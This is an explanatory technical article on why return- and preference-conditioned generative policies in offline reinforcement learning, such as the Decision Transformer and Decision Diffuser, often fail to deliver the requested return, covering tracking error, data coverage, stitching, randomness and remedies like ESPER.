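# Controllability of generative policies: why conditional generation can fail to follow a stated preference

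## Policies that generate behaviour from a stated request

A conditional generative policy is a model that takes a request, called the condition, as input and produces behaviour. The behaviour may be a robot's movements, the moves in a video game, a paragraph of text or an image. The request may be a score to reach, a list of weights for several competing qualities, or a written instruction. The model learns a probability distribution p(x | c), the probability of output x given condition c, from recorded examples and samples from it to generate new outputs. Controllability is how much the outputs change in the requested way when the condition changes.

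Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. A trajectory is the record of one episode (states, actions and rewards in order), and its return is the sum of its rewards. For example, if a walker on a network of nodes receives −1 for every step spent away from its goal and 0 at the goal, the return is minus the length of the path, so −3 is better than −7.

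Classical reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. In the offline setting, the policy learns only from a fixed dataset of trajectories that people or earlier policies recorded. Such datasets usually mix good and bad episodes, and a model that imitates all of them alike reproduces both. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn in *π0.7*, which describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, that naive training on such data averages different ways of doing a task and gives poor results.

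### Labelling after the fact

The way around this is to give the model a description of each trajectory along with the trajectory itself. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) reason in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that even a trajectory that is a poor example of how to earn a high return is a perfect example of how to earn the return it did earn. The label comes from adding up the rewards after the recording, so a trajectory can be labelled with a return of 40 even if nobody asked for 40 at the time. In their full procedure, the program picks a target, runs the policy, replaces the target at every time step with the value actually achieved, fits the policy to the relabelled data by supervised learning, and then raises the targets for the next round. With a fixed dataset, only the labelling and the fitting remain.

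Training then maximises the average of log p(x | c) over the dataset, where c is the label computed from x. At run time the user supplies c to request what they want, but the training objective rewards the policy only for treating c as a description of what happened.

*RvS* (2021) allows the label to be any function of the trajectory, such as a later state or a reward, and reports that plain supervised learning with a simple feedforward network matched more elaborate methods. When the label is just success or failure, the method is called success conditioning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarizes it as "act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Russo counts fine-tuning language models on their own correct answers as an example, and Brun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, adds robot models that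 learn from other robots' successful attempts.

Recent robot policies use after-the-fact labels on a large scale. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to predict how many steps remain until a task succeeds. If an action improves on that prediction by more than a set threshold, it gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Corrections by a human operator always get the positive label. At run time the robot receives the positive label. Ai and colleagues use richer labels: the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a mark on segments that contain a mistake.

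### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treat an episode the way a language model treats a sentence. Each time step contributes three items to the sequence: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go at step t is the sum of all rewards from t to the end, which is easy to compute once the episode is over. The network, a transformer of the GPT type, reads the most recent steps (20 for simulated walking robots, 30 or 50 for Atari games) and learns to predict the recorded action from everything up to the current state. At run time the procedure is a loop:

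1. The user sets a target return, for example 3,600 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.
2. The network receives the target and the current state and predicts an action.
3. The environment carries out the action and yields a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target. If the reward was 3, the target is now 3,597. The loop returns to step 2 until the episode ends.

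The subtraction keeps the number equal to the amount still to be earned, as in training, but it does not settle which target to set at the start. Chen and colleagues used expert performance as the target for most of the simulated robots, but half of that for one whose datasets held lower returns. For two Atari games, they set the target at about five times the best return in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that a target far above every recorded return is a request for extrapolation, and that the training objective does not constrain what the policy does there. Measurement is needed to tell whether the achieved return follows the requested one at all.

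A small experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates what the method can extract from poor data. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each over a network of 20 nodes, then biased its sampling towards high returns, which here meant short paths. The generated paths were close to the shortest possible, although the walks in the data had no goal. The model made 15.8% of these paths by joining pieces of different walks into a path that the data did not contain. The rest could have come straight from the data, so in this small example the condition mostly selected good behaviour that was already there.

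### The Decision Diffuser

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) builds on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded example over many steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise. Running the process in reverse turns pure noise into a new example. In the paper's system, the Decision Diffuser, an example is a sequence of future states, which serves as a plan. The plan leaves out actions because they are often discrete or, like the torques at a robot's joints, change too abruptly to model well. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, learns from the same data which action leads from one state to the next.

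At every time step, the controller observes the current state and starts with a plan of random noise. It overwrites the beginning of the plan with the states observed so far, so that the plan has to continue from where the robot is. Then it removes a little noise, using the condition as an input, and repeats both steps until a clean sequence of states remains. Each denoising step also amplifies the difference that the condition makes, a technique called guidance. The inverse dynamics model takes the current state and the next planned state and outputs the action that leads from one to the other. The robot carries out that single action, and the controller plans again from fresh noise.

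Ajay and colleagues keep the condition constant through the episode, whereas the Decision Transformer's target shrinks as rewards come in. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and request 1. They also condition on constraints and on skills. In one illustration, some recorded trajectories end inside a large circle and others end outside a smaller circle with the same centre. When the user requests both constraints at once, the model generates trajectories that end in the ring between the two circles.

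### Numbers, preference vectors and instructions

A target return is a single number that orders requests along one line, while a preference vector holds several numbers. In the simplest version, these are preference weights. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model weights that sum to 1, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, before the user's prompt. However, the individual entries need not have a meaning. *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to compress a trajectory into a vector, called a preference representation, that places preferred trajectories near one another, and uses such a vector as the condition.

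The third kind of condition is a written instruction, the usual input of a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that maps camera images and text to actions. Ai and colleagues point out that an instruction to open a fridge door does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so their model combines instructions with other kinds of condition. One sample prompt names the task of peeling vegetables and the subtask of picking up the peeler, then adds a speed of 8,000 steps, a quality of 5, no mistake, and the type of motor control. Their experiments always request quality 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile of the task's recorded episodes, which is faster than most of the data. These settings are sensible for getting good performance, but the experiments give little evidence about whether a request for quality 3 would produce quality 3.

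### From comparisons to scores

People often cannot put a number on behaviour but can say which of two examples they like better. The robotics paper *PrefO2O* (2026) gives the usual reason for collecting such judgements, which is that a comparison is often easier to supply than a demonstration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds on each pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The database stored both clips with the verdict, counted a tie as half a preference for each clip, and omitted pairs the contractors declined to compare.

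The Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in terms of hidden strengths: each item has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score R, then for clips A and B

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

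For clips of behaviour, R is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. If clips A and B score 2 and 1, their strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when a person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B, so a choice of B changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins. They also assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

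The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The zero point of a learned score is therefore arbitrary, and a request for "a score of 5" has no meaning apart from the model that assigned it. A more important limitation here is that when the model fits one score to comparisons from many people, their disagreements end up in the score as noise or as an average.

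### Controllability and fitting one preference

He et al. use "alignment" more narrowly than is common, to mean optimising a model towards one global preference that does not change at run time. They use "controllability" for behaviour that varies systematically with the preference a user specifies. In one of their test cases, a simulated fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, with a separate reward for each. Suppose one user wants four parts wood to one part fish, and another wants the reverse. A policy fitted to the average of these preferences delivers equal amounts of wood and fish to both users, so it may be very efficient and still give neither user the ratio they requested.

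A higher reward is therefore not always a better result, as He and colleagues stress for their own evaluation. The same is true of target returns. A policy that achieves a return of 3,600 whether the user requests 1,000, 2,000 or 3,600 performs well but is not controllable.

### Habit, request and the information between them

Bayes' rule shows how a request competes with what a policy would do anyway. In the form that Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, apply to robots, with o for the observation, a for the action and c for the condition,

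P(a | o, c) ∝ P(a | o) · P(c | a, o).

The probability of an action is proportional to the product of two factors, habit and fit. Habit is how common the action is in this situation across all requests. Fit is how probable this request is, given that someone took this action in this situation.

Lian and colleagues mention a scene with a bowl, a drawer and a stove, in which the instruction may be to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Suppose the bowl goes into the drawer in 70% of the recordings and onto the stove in the other 30%, and the instruction now names the stove. If the model scores the fit between the instruction and a movement at 0.95 for the stove and 0.05 for the drawer, multiplying each score by that movement's share of the recordings gives 0.285 and 0.035, so the stove gets 89% of the probability. If the model gives both movements the same score, the instruction has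 no effect and the drawer keeps its 70%.

Numerical requests work the same way. Russo considers two slot-machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, under a policy that has so far pulled each equally often. Success is nearly as probable after one arm as after the other, so conditioning on success only moves the policy from 50–50 to 49.5–50.5, even though always pulling the better arm was possible.

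Entropy and mutual information put a size on this. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possibilities. If the drawer and stove instructions are equally common in the bowl scene, the uncertainty about the instruction is 1 bit. If they occur 70% and 30% of the time it is 0.88 bits, and if only one ever occurs it is 0. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the action reduces that uncertainty:

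I(c; a | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | a, o).

When the two instructions are equally likely, a robot that always does the named task has a mutual information of 1 bit, because its behaviour fully identifies the instruction. If the robot goes to the drawer every time, its behaviour reveals nothing about the instruction and the value is 0. If it does the named task nine times in ten, the value is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information can never exceed the uncertainty in the instruction. It also doesn't measure whether the response is correct, so a robot that always goes to the drawer when told "stove" and to the stove when told "drawer" still gets the full 1 bit.

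### Four ways to miss a request

The simplest failure is that the policy's behaviour does not change when the condition does. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying an encoding of the target into every intermediate layer of the network, so that the policy could not easily ignore it.

A policy may also respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount. A user who raises the target from 1,000 to 2,000 might get 1,400 or 2,600. Rank correlation, one of the metrics He and colleagues use, does not detect this error because it measures only whether larger requests bring larger results.

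A policy sometimes fulfils a request only by luck. A label attached to a trajectory after the fact records its outcome, whether skill or chance produced it. If a reckless bet once succeeded, a request for a high return can lead the policy to make the same bet, and the user gets that return only if the bet succeeds again. Russo makes the general point that imitation copies the actions of successful episodes but cannot re-create their luck.

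Finally, a policy can follow a request but also make changes the user did not ask for. A language model told to be brief may also turn curt, and a robot told to hurry may grip harder. Evaluators can detect these changes only by measuring qualities the user did not mention.

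## Requested return and achieved return

A response curve is the most direct way to check whether a policy delivers the return a user asks for. An evaluator chooses a series of target returns, runs the policy for several episodes at each one, and plots the average return achieved against the return requested. Ideally, the curve follows the diagonal, where the two are equal. A horizontal line means the request has no effect. A rising line with a slope below 1 means the policy responds too weakly, and a line parallel to the diagonal but above it means the policy exceeds every request by the same amount. A curve can also change shape along its length, for example by following the diagonal at first, levelling off, and then falling.

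Averages can hide errors. If a user requests a return of 50 and half of the episodes return 0 while the other half return 100, the curve is on the diagonal at that point, although every episode missed by 50. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the absolute difference between the target and the achieved return. The paper uses seven evenly spaced targets from the range of returns in the training data, leaving out the top and bottom 5%, and rescales returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On this scale, a policy that ignores the request and always returns 50 has an average error of 28.6, which is a useful baseline for the measured errors.

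### Curves for the Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues plotted achieved return against requested return for the Decision Transformer on Atari games and simulated robots. The two were highly correlated on every task, and nearly equal on Pong, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and Walker. On the game Seaquest, the model could exceed the return of the best episode in its training data when the requested return was higher than that episode's.

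The robot data came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded trajectories. Its scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. The "medium" datasets come from one policy that scores about a third as high as the expert. The "medium-replay" datasets contain trajectories from the training of such a policy, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix medium and expert behaviour in equal parts. Chen and colleagues plotted their robot curves from medium-replay data, which has the widest mix of skill below the medium policy's level.

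Later measurements are less favourable. Tanaka and colleagues found errors of 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker on medium-replay data, consistent with the original curves, but 23.2 for Ant, a four-legged robot. On the medium datasets, the errors for Ant and HalfCheetah were about 37, larger than the error from always returning 50. Part of this error comes from the rescaling, which magnifies every miss because a single policy produces a narrow spread of returns. On Pong, where the 2021 curve had looked nearly perfect, the error was 20.4. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues plotted averages, in which misses above and below the target cancel.

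The Ant policy failed by doing too well. The part of the target still to be earned should be zero when the episode ends. For every target that Tanaka and colleagues tried on Ant's medium-replay data, this remainder fell in nearly a straight line to far below zero. The robot kept earning at the same pace after it had reached the requested total. They trace this to how little attention the network pays to the target, and their redesign feeds the target in through a separate path. Judging by their per-task results, the redesign lowers the average error by about 45% on the robots and 69% on Atari. (The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these look like the shares of error that remained.)

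### Good scores with poor tracking

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested requests across the whole D4RL scale in steps of 100 units of return, with 30 episodes per request. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return barely changed with the request. They also compared designs that add a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action (the action's Q-value). The table shows each design's average D4RL score over nine datasets when the request is high, and its average tracking error (the root mean squared difference between requested and achieved scores).

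| Design | Average score | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer (convolution in place of attention) | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT (critic favours high-value actions) | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS (critic favours high-value actions) | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT (critic checks the order of requests) | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score well and track worst, because they push the policy towards the most valuable action whatever the user requested.

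Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, shifts the requested return by a random amount during training and compares the actions that the policy proposes for the original and shifted requests. It applies a penalty only when the higher request produces the action with the lower Q-value, and the penalty is the difference between the two Q-values. The method also trains the critic on actions that the policy proposes for raised requests, so that the critic learns about better behaviour than the data's average. The penalty enforces only the order of requests, and the policy still learns how much return each request should produce from imitating labelled trajectories.

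A policy can have a high tracking error because it ignores the requested return or because it cannot reach it. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the Decision Transformer's best score is 42.6. If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that tracks them perfectly up to 42.6 and then levels off has an error of about 25, while a policy that always scores 42.6 has an error of about 30. The Decision Transformer's measured error was 29.2, so it was close to ignoring the request. Q-ALIGN DT reaches 65.3 on the same data. Perfect tracking up to that score would give an error of 11.8, and its measured error was 12.4, so nearly all of its error comes from requests it cannot meet.

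The same method can appear to follow requested returns well or poorly depending on the range of requests tested. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, Tanaka and colleagues report an error of 1.8 for their redesign, using targets within the data's range. Yang and Zhang tested the same design with requests up to expert level and measured an error of 50. The two error scales differ, but on Yang and Zhang's scale, a policy that levelled off at its best score of about 41 would have an error no higher than about 30. An error of 50 means that returns dropped steeply once requests went beyond the data's range.

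### A diffusion planner and a safety limit

The Decision Diffuser also misses its targets. Yu and colleagues plotted its requested and achieved returns on Hopper's medium-expert data to motivate their own preference-based method. The achieved return did not rise smoothly with the requested return, and in practice users set a target of 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1 because those values happen to work. The dataset may partly explain this, since it combines data from two policies of very different skill and has few examples in between. The plot shows a single curve for one task, so it does not establish how diffusion planners behave in general.

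Errors matter more when the condition is a safety limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes one target for total reward and another for total cost, which measures how unsafe the episode was. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) fixed the reward target at the return of the best recorded trajectory and varied the cost target. One of their three example policies exceeded the requested cost, another stayed far below it, and the third did both, depending on the target.

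In the main comparison, the cost limit was 20 and the reward target was the highest reward in the data. The policy exceeded the limit in two of nine tasks. In Ant-Circle, its cost was 2.23 times the limit, and its reward was 0.47 on a scale from 0 for the worst recorded trajectory to 1 for the best. In Hopper-Velocity, its cost was 12% of the limit and its reward was 0.68. These reward shortfalls do not all count against the policy, because the trajectory with the highest reward may have had a cost much higher than 20. In that case, no recorded trajectory had the requested combination of reward and cost.

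### Why coverage matters

A request that never occurs in a given state has no recorded action for the policy to imitate. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put a bound on the damage. For a policy trained on unlimited data,

requested return − expected return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, α is the probability that an episode in the data from the same starting state had exactly the requested return, and ε is the probability that a step turns out differently from usual. If every step is deterministic, ε is 0 and the shortfall disappears, provided that α is above 0. With a finite dataset, the size of α matters even in the deterministic case, because a second bound multiplies the effect of training error by 1/α. Under that bound, the loss can be 100 times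 as large for a request that matches one episode in 1,000 as for a request that matches one in ten.

These bounds limit only how far the achieved return can fall below the requested return. A policy that achieves a return of 5,000 when 1,000 was requested satisfies them, so they would not have ruled out the overshoot in Ant.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a deterministic environment where the data needed grows exponentially. The recorded policy starts by choosing a good branch or a poor branch with equal probability. In the good branch, each unit of reward requires an action that the policy took 10% of the time. In the poor branch, each half unit requires an action that it took 50% of the time. A return of 3 therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.1³ through the good branch and 0.5 × 0.5⁶ through the poor one. A policy conditioned on a return of 3 picks the poor branch 94% of the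 time, because most recorded episodes with that return took the poor branch.

Only a requested return above H/2 identifies the good branch, because the poor branch cannot produce a return that high. Such returns occur with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), which is one in ten billion for an episode of H = 20 steps. Methods that learn the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they need examples of each step rather than of a complete excellent episode.

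In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse how a diffusion model's error grows with the requested reward. They learn a reward function from a small labelled dataset, use it to label a large unlabelled one, and train a diffusion model to generate examples with a requested reward. Their bound on the shortfall is the sum of three errors: mistakes in the learned reward, inaccurate generation within the region where the data lie, and a loss for examples that leave this region. In a simplified case, the second error grows in proportion to the target up to a threshold set by the number of directions in which the data actually vary, and with the square of the target beyond it.

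Their simulation used data with 64 coordinates that varied in only 16 directions. The average reward rose almost in line with the target while the target was small, then fell as the target rose further. In a second experiment, they steered the image generator Stable Diffusion with a reward network that happened to give colourful scenes higher rewards, and generated 100 images for each combination of target and steering strength. As the target rose, the learned network's predicted reward rose too, but the gap between the predicted and true rewards widened. A user who checks results with the same learned reward that steers the model would therefore overestimate how well they meet the request. A later analysis, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), uses no separate reward estimate, but its bound still depends on how far the request moves the model from its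 training data.

### Requests beyond the best recorded episode

Users often want a higher return than any in the data, so how a policy responds to such requests matters in practice. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, the simple feedforward policy. On Walker's medium-replay data, RvS's performance peaked near the best recorded return and then dropped quickly as the target increased, while the Decision Transformer's levelled off. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, RvS scored −0.4 and the Decision Transformer scored 34.5 when the target was expert performance.

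Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer remains stable when given an unusual target return because it can ignore the target. The return and the state enter the network as separate items, so it can give the return little weight. To test this, they merged the two into one item that the network could not ignore. The modified model followed its target closely but broke down when the target went beyond the range of the data, as RvS did. The original model's stability and its poor tracking may therefore have the same cause. This would also explain why the redesign by Tanaka and colleagues tracked its target so well within the data's range and so badly outside it.

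Their remedy for RvS has two parts, and the first is to reweight the data. The program sorts trajectories by return into 20 bins and draws from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + 0.01) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ),

where f is the bin's share of the data, r its average return, r* the highest return in the dataset, and κ the distance from r* down to the 90th percentile. Suppose r* is 100 and κ is 40. A top bin with 1% of the trajectories gets a weight of 0.5, and a bin with 30% of them and an average return of 20 gets about 0.13. Training then draws from the top bin nearly four times as often, although it holds one thirtieth as many trajectories.

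Reweighting raised performance at high targets, but RvS still failed at targets slightly above the dataset's maximum. The second part of the method addresses this by adding a random amount to the labels of the best 5% of trajectories, enough to raise each label to the dataset's maximum or beyond. The policy is still trained to reproduce the recorded actions, so it learns to produce the best behaviour in the data when the target is unattainable. With both parts, RvS's average score over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5, and its score on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data rose from −0.4 to 40.4. The Decision Transformer's average rose from 66.7 to 71.9.

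With the remedy, the achieved return plateaus at high targets. A user who requests 100 may still get 40, but no longer gets 0. High targets are therefore safe to use but still inaccurate. The reweighting also leaves the policy fewer low-return examples for learning to meet modest requests.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more drastic form of reweighting: they dropped the requested return and imitated only the best episodes. On the robot tasks, imitating the best 10% of the data scored 56.7 on average, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On the Atari game Breakout, where they had much less data, imitation scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. So when data are plentiful, asking for a high return has roughly the same effect as filtering the data. When data are scarce, the conditional model does better because it also learns from mediocre episodes.

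### Joining pieces of different episodes

Sometimes the data contain every step of an excellent episode, but no single recording contains them all. Suppose rewards come only at the end of an episode. One recorded path goes from the start S through a state B and ends with a reward of 20. Another begins at a different start, also passes through B, and ends with a reward of 100. A third goes from S through C and ends with a reward of 50. The user at S requests a return of 100.

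The best route is to go from S to B and then to the good end. But at S, the move towards B is labelled 20 and the move towards C is labelled 50. No example at S has the label 100, so the network has to extrapolate from data in which higher returns go with C. It is likely to choose C and get 50. If it did reach B, the network would head for the good end when given the target of 100. The mistake happens at S because each label there records how a single episode continued. More recordings may not help. If every episode that goes from S to B then turns towards the poor end, the best route never appears in the data, however large the dataset.

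Methods based on dynamic programming, such as Q-learning, handle this case by passing values backwards. They value B at 100, the best return that can follow from it, so they also value the move from S to B at 100. Researchers call this stitching. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that return-conditioned policies that see only the current state and target cannot stitch in general. They construct two environments with different rewards whose datasets look identical when reduced to states, actions and returns-to-go. Any such policy must miss the best return by at least half a unit in one of them, even though the data include every action in every state. Their second theorem extends the result to Decision Transformers with any length of history, which fail with some probability.

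These results show that stitching is not guaranteed, but it can still happen in particular cases. In Chen and colleagues' network experiment, about a sixth of the short paths joined pieces of different walks. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) calls the lack of stitching a critical limitation, but cites several methods that have shown some stitching in experiments.

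Some remedies change the labels. If a critic estimates that B can lead to 100, the program can relabel the move from S to B with 100 instead of 20. For tasks with a goal rather than a score, *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) builds the estimated probability of reaching the goal into supervised learning and maximises it.

Advantage conditioning, which Amin and colleagues use in their robot model, labels an action by whether it leads to a higher return than the average from the same state. In the example, both exits from B are equally common, so B is worth 60 on average. The good exit returns 100, which is 40 above that average, so it gets a positive label. At S, a move to B is worth 60 and a move to C is worth 50, so the move to B also gets a positive label, and a policy that always receives the positive label reaches the good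 end. However, if the path through C had returned 70, the averages would have favoured C, although 100 was available through B. The labels also depend on accurate value estimates, and because a label has only two settings, nobody can use it to request a specific return such as 50.

Zhou and colleagues add the missing episodes to the data instead. They train one network to predict how the environment responds to actions and another to imitate the recorded behaviour, then use both to generate new episodes. From S, the imitator goes to B half of the time and then takes the good exit half of the time, so about a quarter of the simulated episodes follow the missing path. A return-conditioned policy trained on these episodes has examples at S with the label 100. Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods on several simulated robot problems. The approach depends on an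 accurate model of the environment, and rare combinations remain rare in simulation. If the best route needs ten such 50/50 choices in a row, about one simulated episode in 1,000 will contain it.

### Choosing the target by measurement

A user can also keep the policy unchanged and search for the request that produces the desired result. If a request for 70 reliably yields 50, a user who wants 50 can request 70. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common difficulty in choosing a target: a low one may reproduce mediocre trajectories, and a high one may take the model outside its data. Nguyen and colleagues found no general rule for making this choice. For RvS, the best target was 0.8 times the highest recorded return on Walker's medium data and 1.0 times on the other two Walker datasets. They also object to tuning the target by trial, because it requires running the policy in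 the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Wachi and colleagues accept the need for trials and try to make them safe. They keep the trained Constrained Decision Transformer fixed and search over only two numbers, the reward target and the cost target. They search with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth curve from a few measured points and gives a margin of uncertainty at each point. They partly justify this choice by proving that, if the environment has almost no randomness and the data cover the request, the difference between achieved and requested returns is approximately a smooth random curve that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, plus a small bias.

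The search starts from a pair of targets known to be safe. After each trial, the program updates its estimates and permits a new pair only if a pessimistic estimate of its cost is below the limit. It first tries the permitted pairs with the most uncertain estimates, to enlarge the safe region, and then looks for the highest reward inside that region. If the assumptions hold, every trial stays within the limit with a probability the user sets in advance. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate statistical model can still lead to a few unsafe trials.

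With a cost limit of 20, the method met the limit on average in all nine tasks, which none of the six baseline methods did. The unadjusted policy uses the same network and settings, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the targets. In Ant-Circle, the cost fell from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. In Hopper-Velocity, the reward rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and the cost rose from 0.12 to 0.42 times the limit, so the unadjusted policy had been more cautious than the limit required.

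Measurement can find the best request, but it cannot add behaviour that the policy lacks. In Walker2d-Velocity, the reward was 0.80 before the search and 0.79 after it, with the permitted cost almost unused both times. The guarantee is similarly limited to finding nearly the best pair of targets for the given policy, and a different policy might do much better within the same cost limit.

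## Asking for an outcome and causing it

A policy trained on labelled recordings responds to a request for an outcome by taking the actions that earlier policies took when that outcome occurred. Repeating those actions brings the outcome about again if the environment always reacts to an action in the same way, but may not if chance plays a part.

Suppose a policy can choose between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The dataset contains each action half of the time. By Bayes' rule, the share of gambles among the episodes that returned 10 is

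P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

A policy conditioned on a return of 10 therefore gambles every time. This raises the chance of getting 10 from 0.05 in the data to 0.10, but it lowers the average return from 3 to 1, a fifth of what the safe action would have earned the user.

The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so neither a larger dataset nor a better network would change the result. Requests for returns of 0, 5 and 10 produce average returns of 1, 5 and 1, respectively. The average return rises and then falls as the request increases. The same pattern occurs when requests go beyond the range of the data, but here all three requested returns appear in the dataset.

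### Why a little randomness is enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the shortfall from a requested return, but the bound is small only if the data cover that return and the environment is nearly deterministic. To come close to the best possible policy, the user must also know the best achievable average return in advance and request it. Methods based on dynamic programming need neither a nearly deterministic environment nor a well-chosen target.

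A policy can fall far short of the requested outcome even when the environment is almost deterministic. In the paper's simplest example, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If ε is one in 1,000, a policy asked for a reward of 1 falls short by 0.999 on average. The bound divides ε by the share of episodes that match the request, which here is also one in 1,000, so the two cancel.

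In a second example with the same structure as the gamble above, a safe action gives a reward of 1 − ε, and a gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability ε. A request for 1 always selects the gamble. A request for 1 − ε would solve the problem, as a request for 5 does in the first example.

Their third example has no such solution, because the only possible returns are 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Successes from each action therefore make up 9% of all episodes, so a policy conditioned on success chooses between the two actions evenly and succeeds half of the time. Conditioning on a return of 0 instead lowers the success rate further.

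Standard benchmarks rarely reveal the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the commonly used simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so a policy can succeed by replaying a promising sequence of actions. The response curves for those tasks therefore give little evidence about how the same policies would behave in conversation or traffic.

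Randomness does not always hurt performance. In a pricing simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a shop sells up to 30 units over 20 periods while demand varies at random. RvS earned 97.0% of the best possible average, the Decision Transformer 96.3%, and plain imitation 96.8%. The recorded prices were already good, and the target of about 184 was close to the best policy's average of 192, so conditioning on that target did not select for lucky episodes.

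### Conditioning on average results

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy can reliably deliver a requested outcome if and only if knowing the outcome leaves the probabilities of the environment's reactions unchanged. In the example, the gamble pays 10 in 10% of all the episodes that contain it, but in 100% of those labelled 10. A policy trained on the episodes labelled 10 therefore learns from data in which the gamble always wins. The label "gambled" meets the condition, because the chance of winning is 10% with or without it.

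Their method, ESPER, builds such labels in three stages:

1. One network sorts trajectories into clusters while another tries to predict each next state from the history and the cluster. Training penalises the first network whenever the cluster improves these predictions, so the clusters lose information about luck. It also rewards clusters that help to predict the actions, because otherwise a single cluster would satisfy the penalty.
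2. A further network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

Ideally, every safe episode in the example gets the label 5 and every gamble gets the label 1, whether it won or lost. A request for 5 then leads to the safe action. A request for 10 matches no label, which is correct because no policy can average 10.

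Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with chance events. In the gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5, and the last also loses on average. When the user requests 1, an ordinary return-conditioned policy takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of neglecting the rightmost column, and part of the data comes from a policy that always plays there. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, the policy gets a reward of 1 for creating a tile worth 128.

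The table shows the best average return that each method reached, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) learns the values of actions and keeps its estimates low for actions that are rare in the data.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

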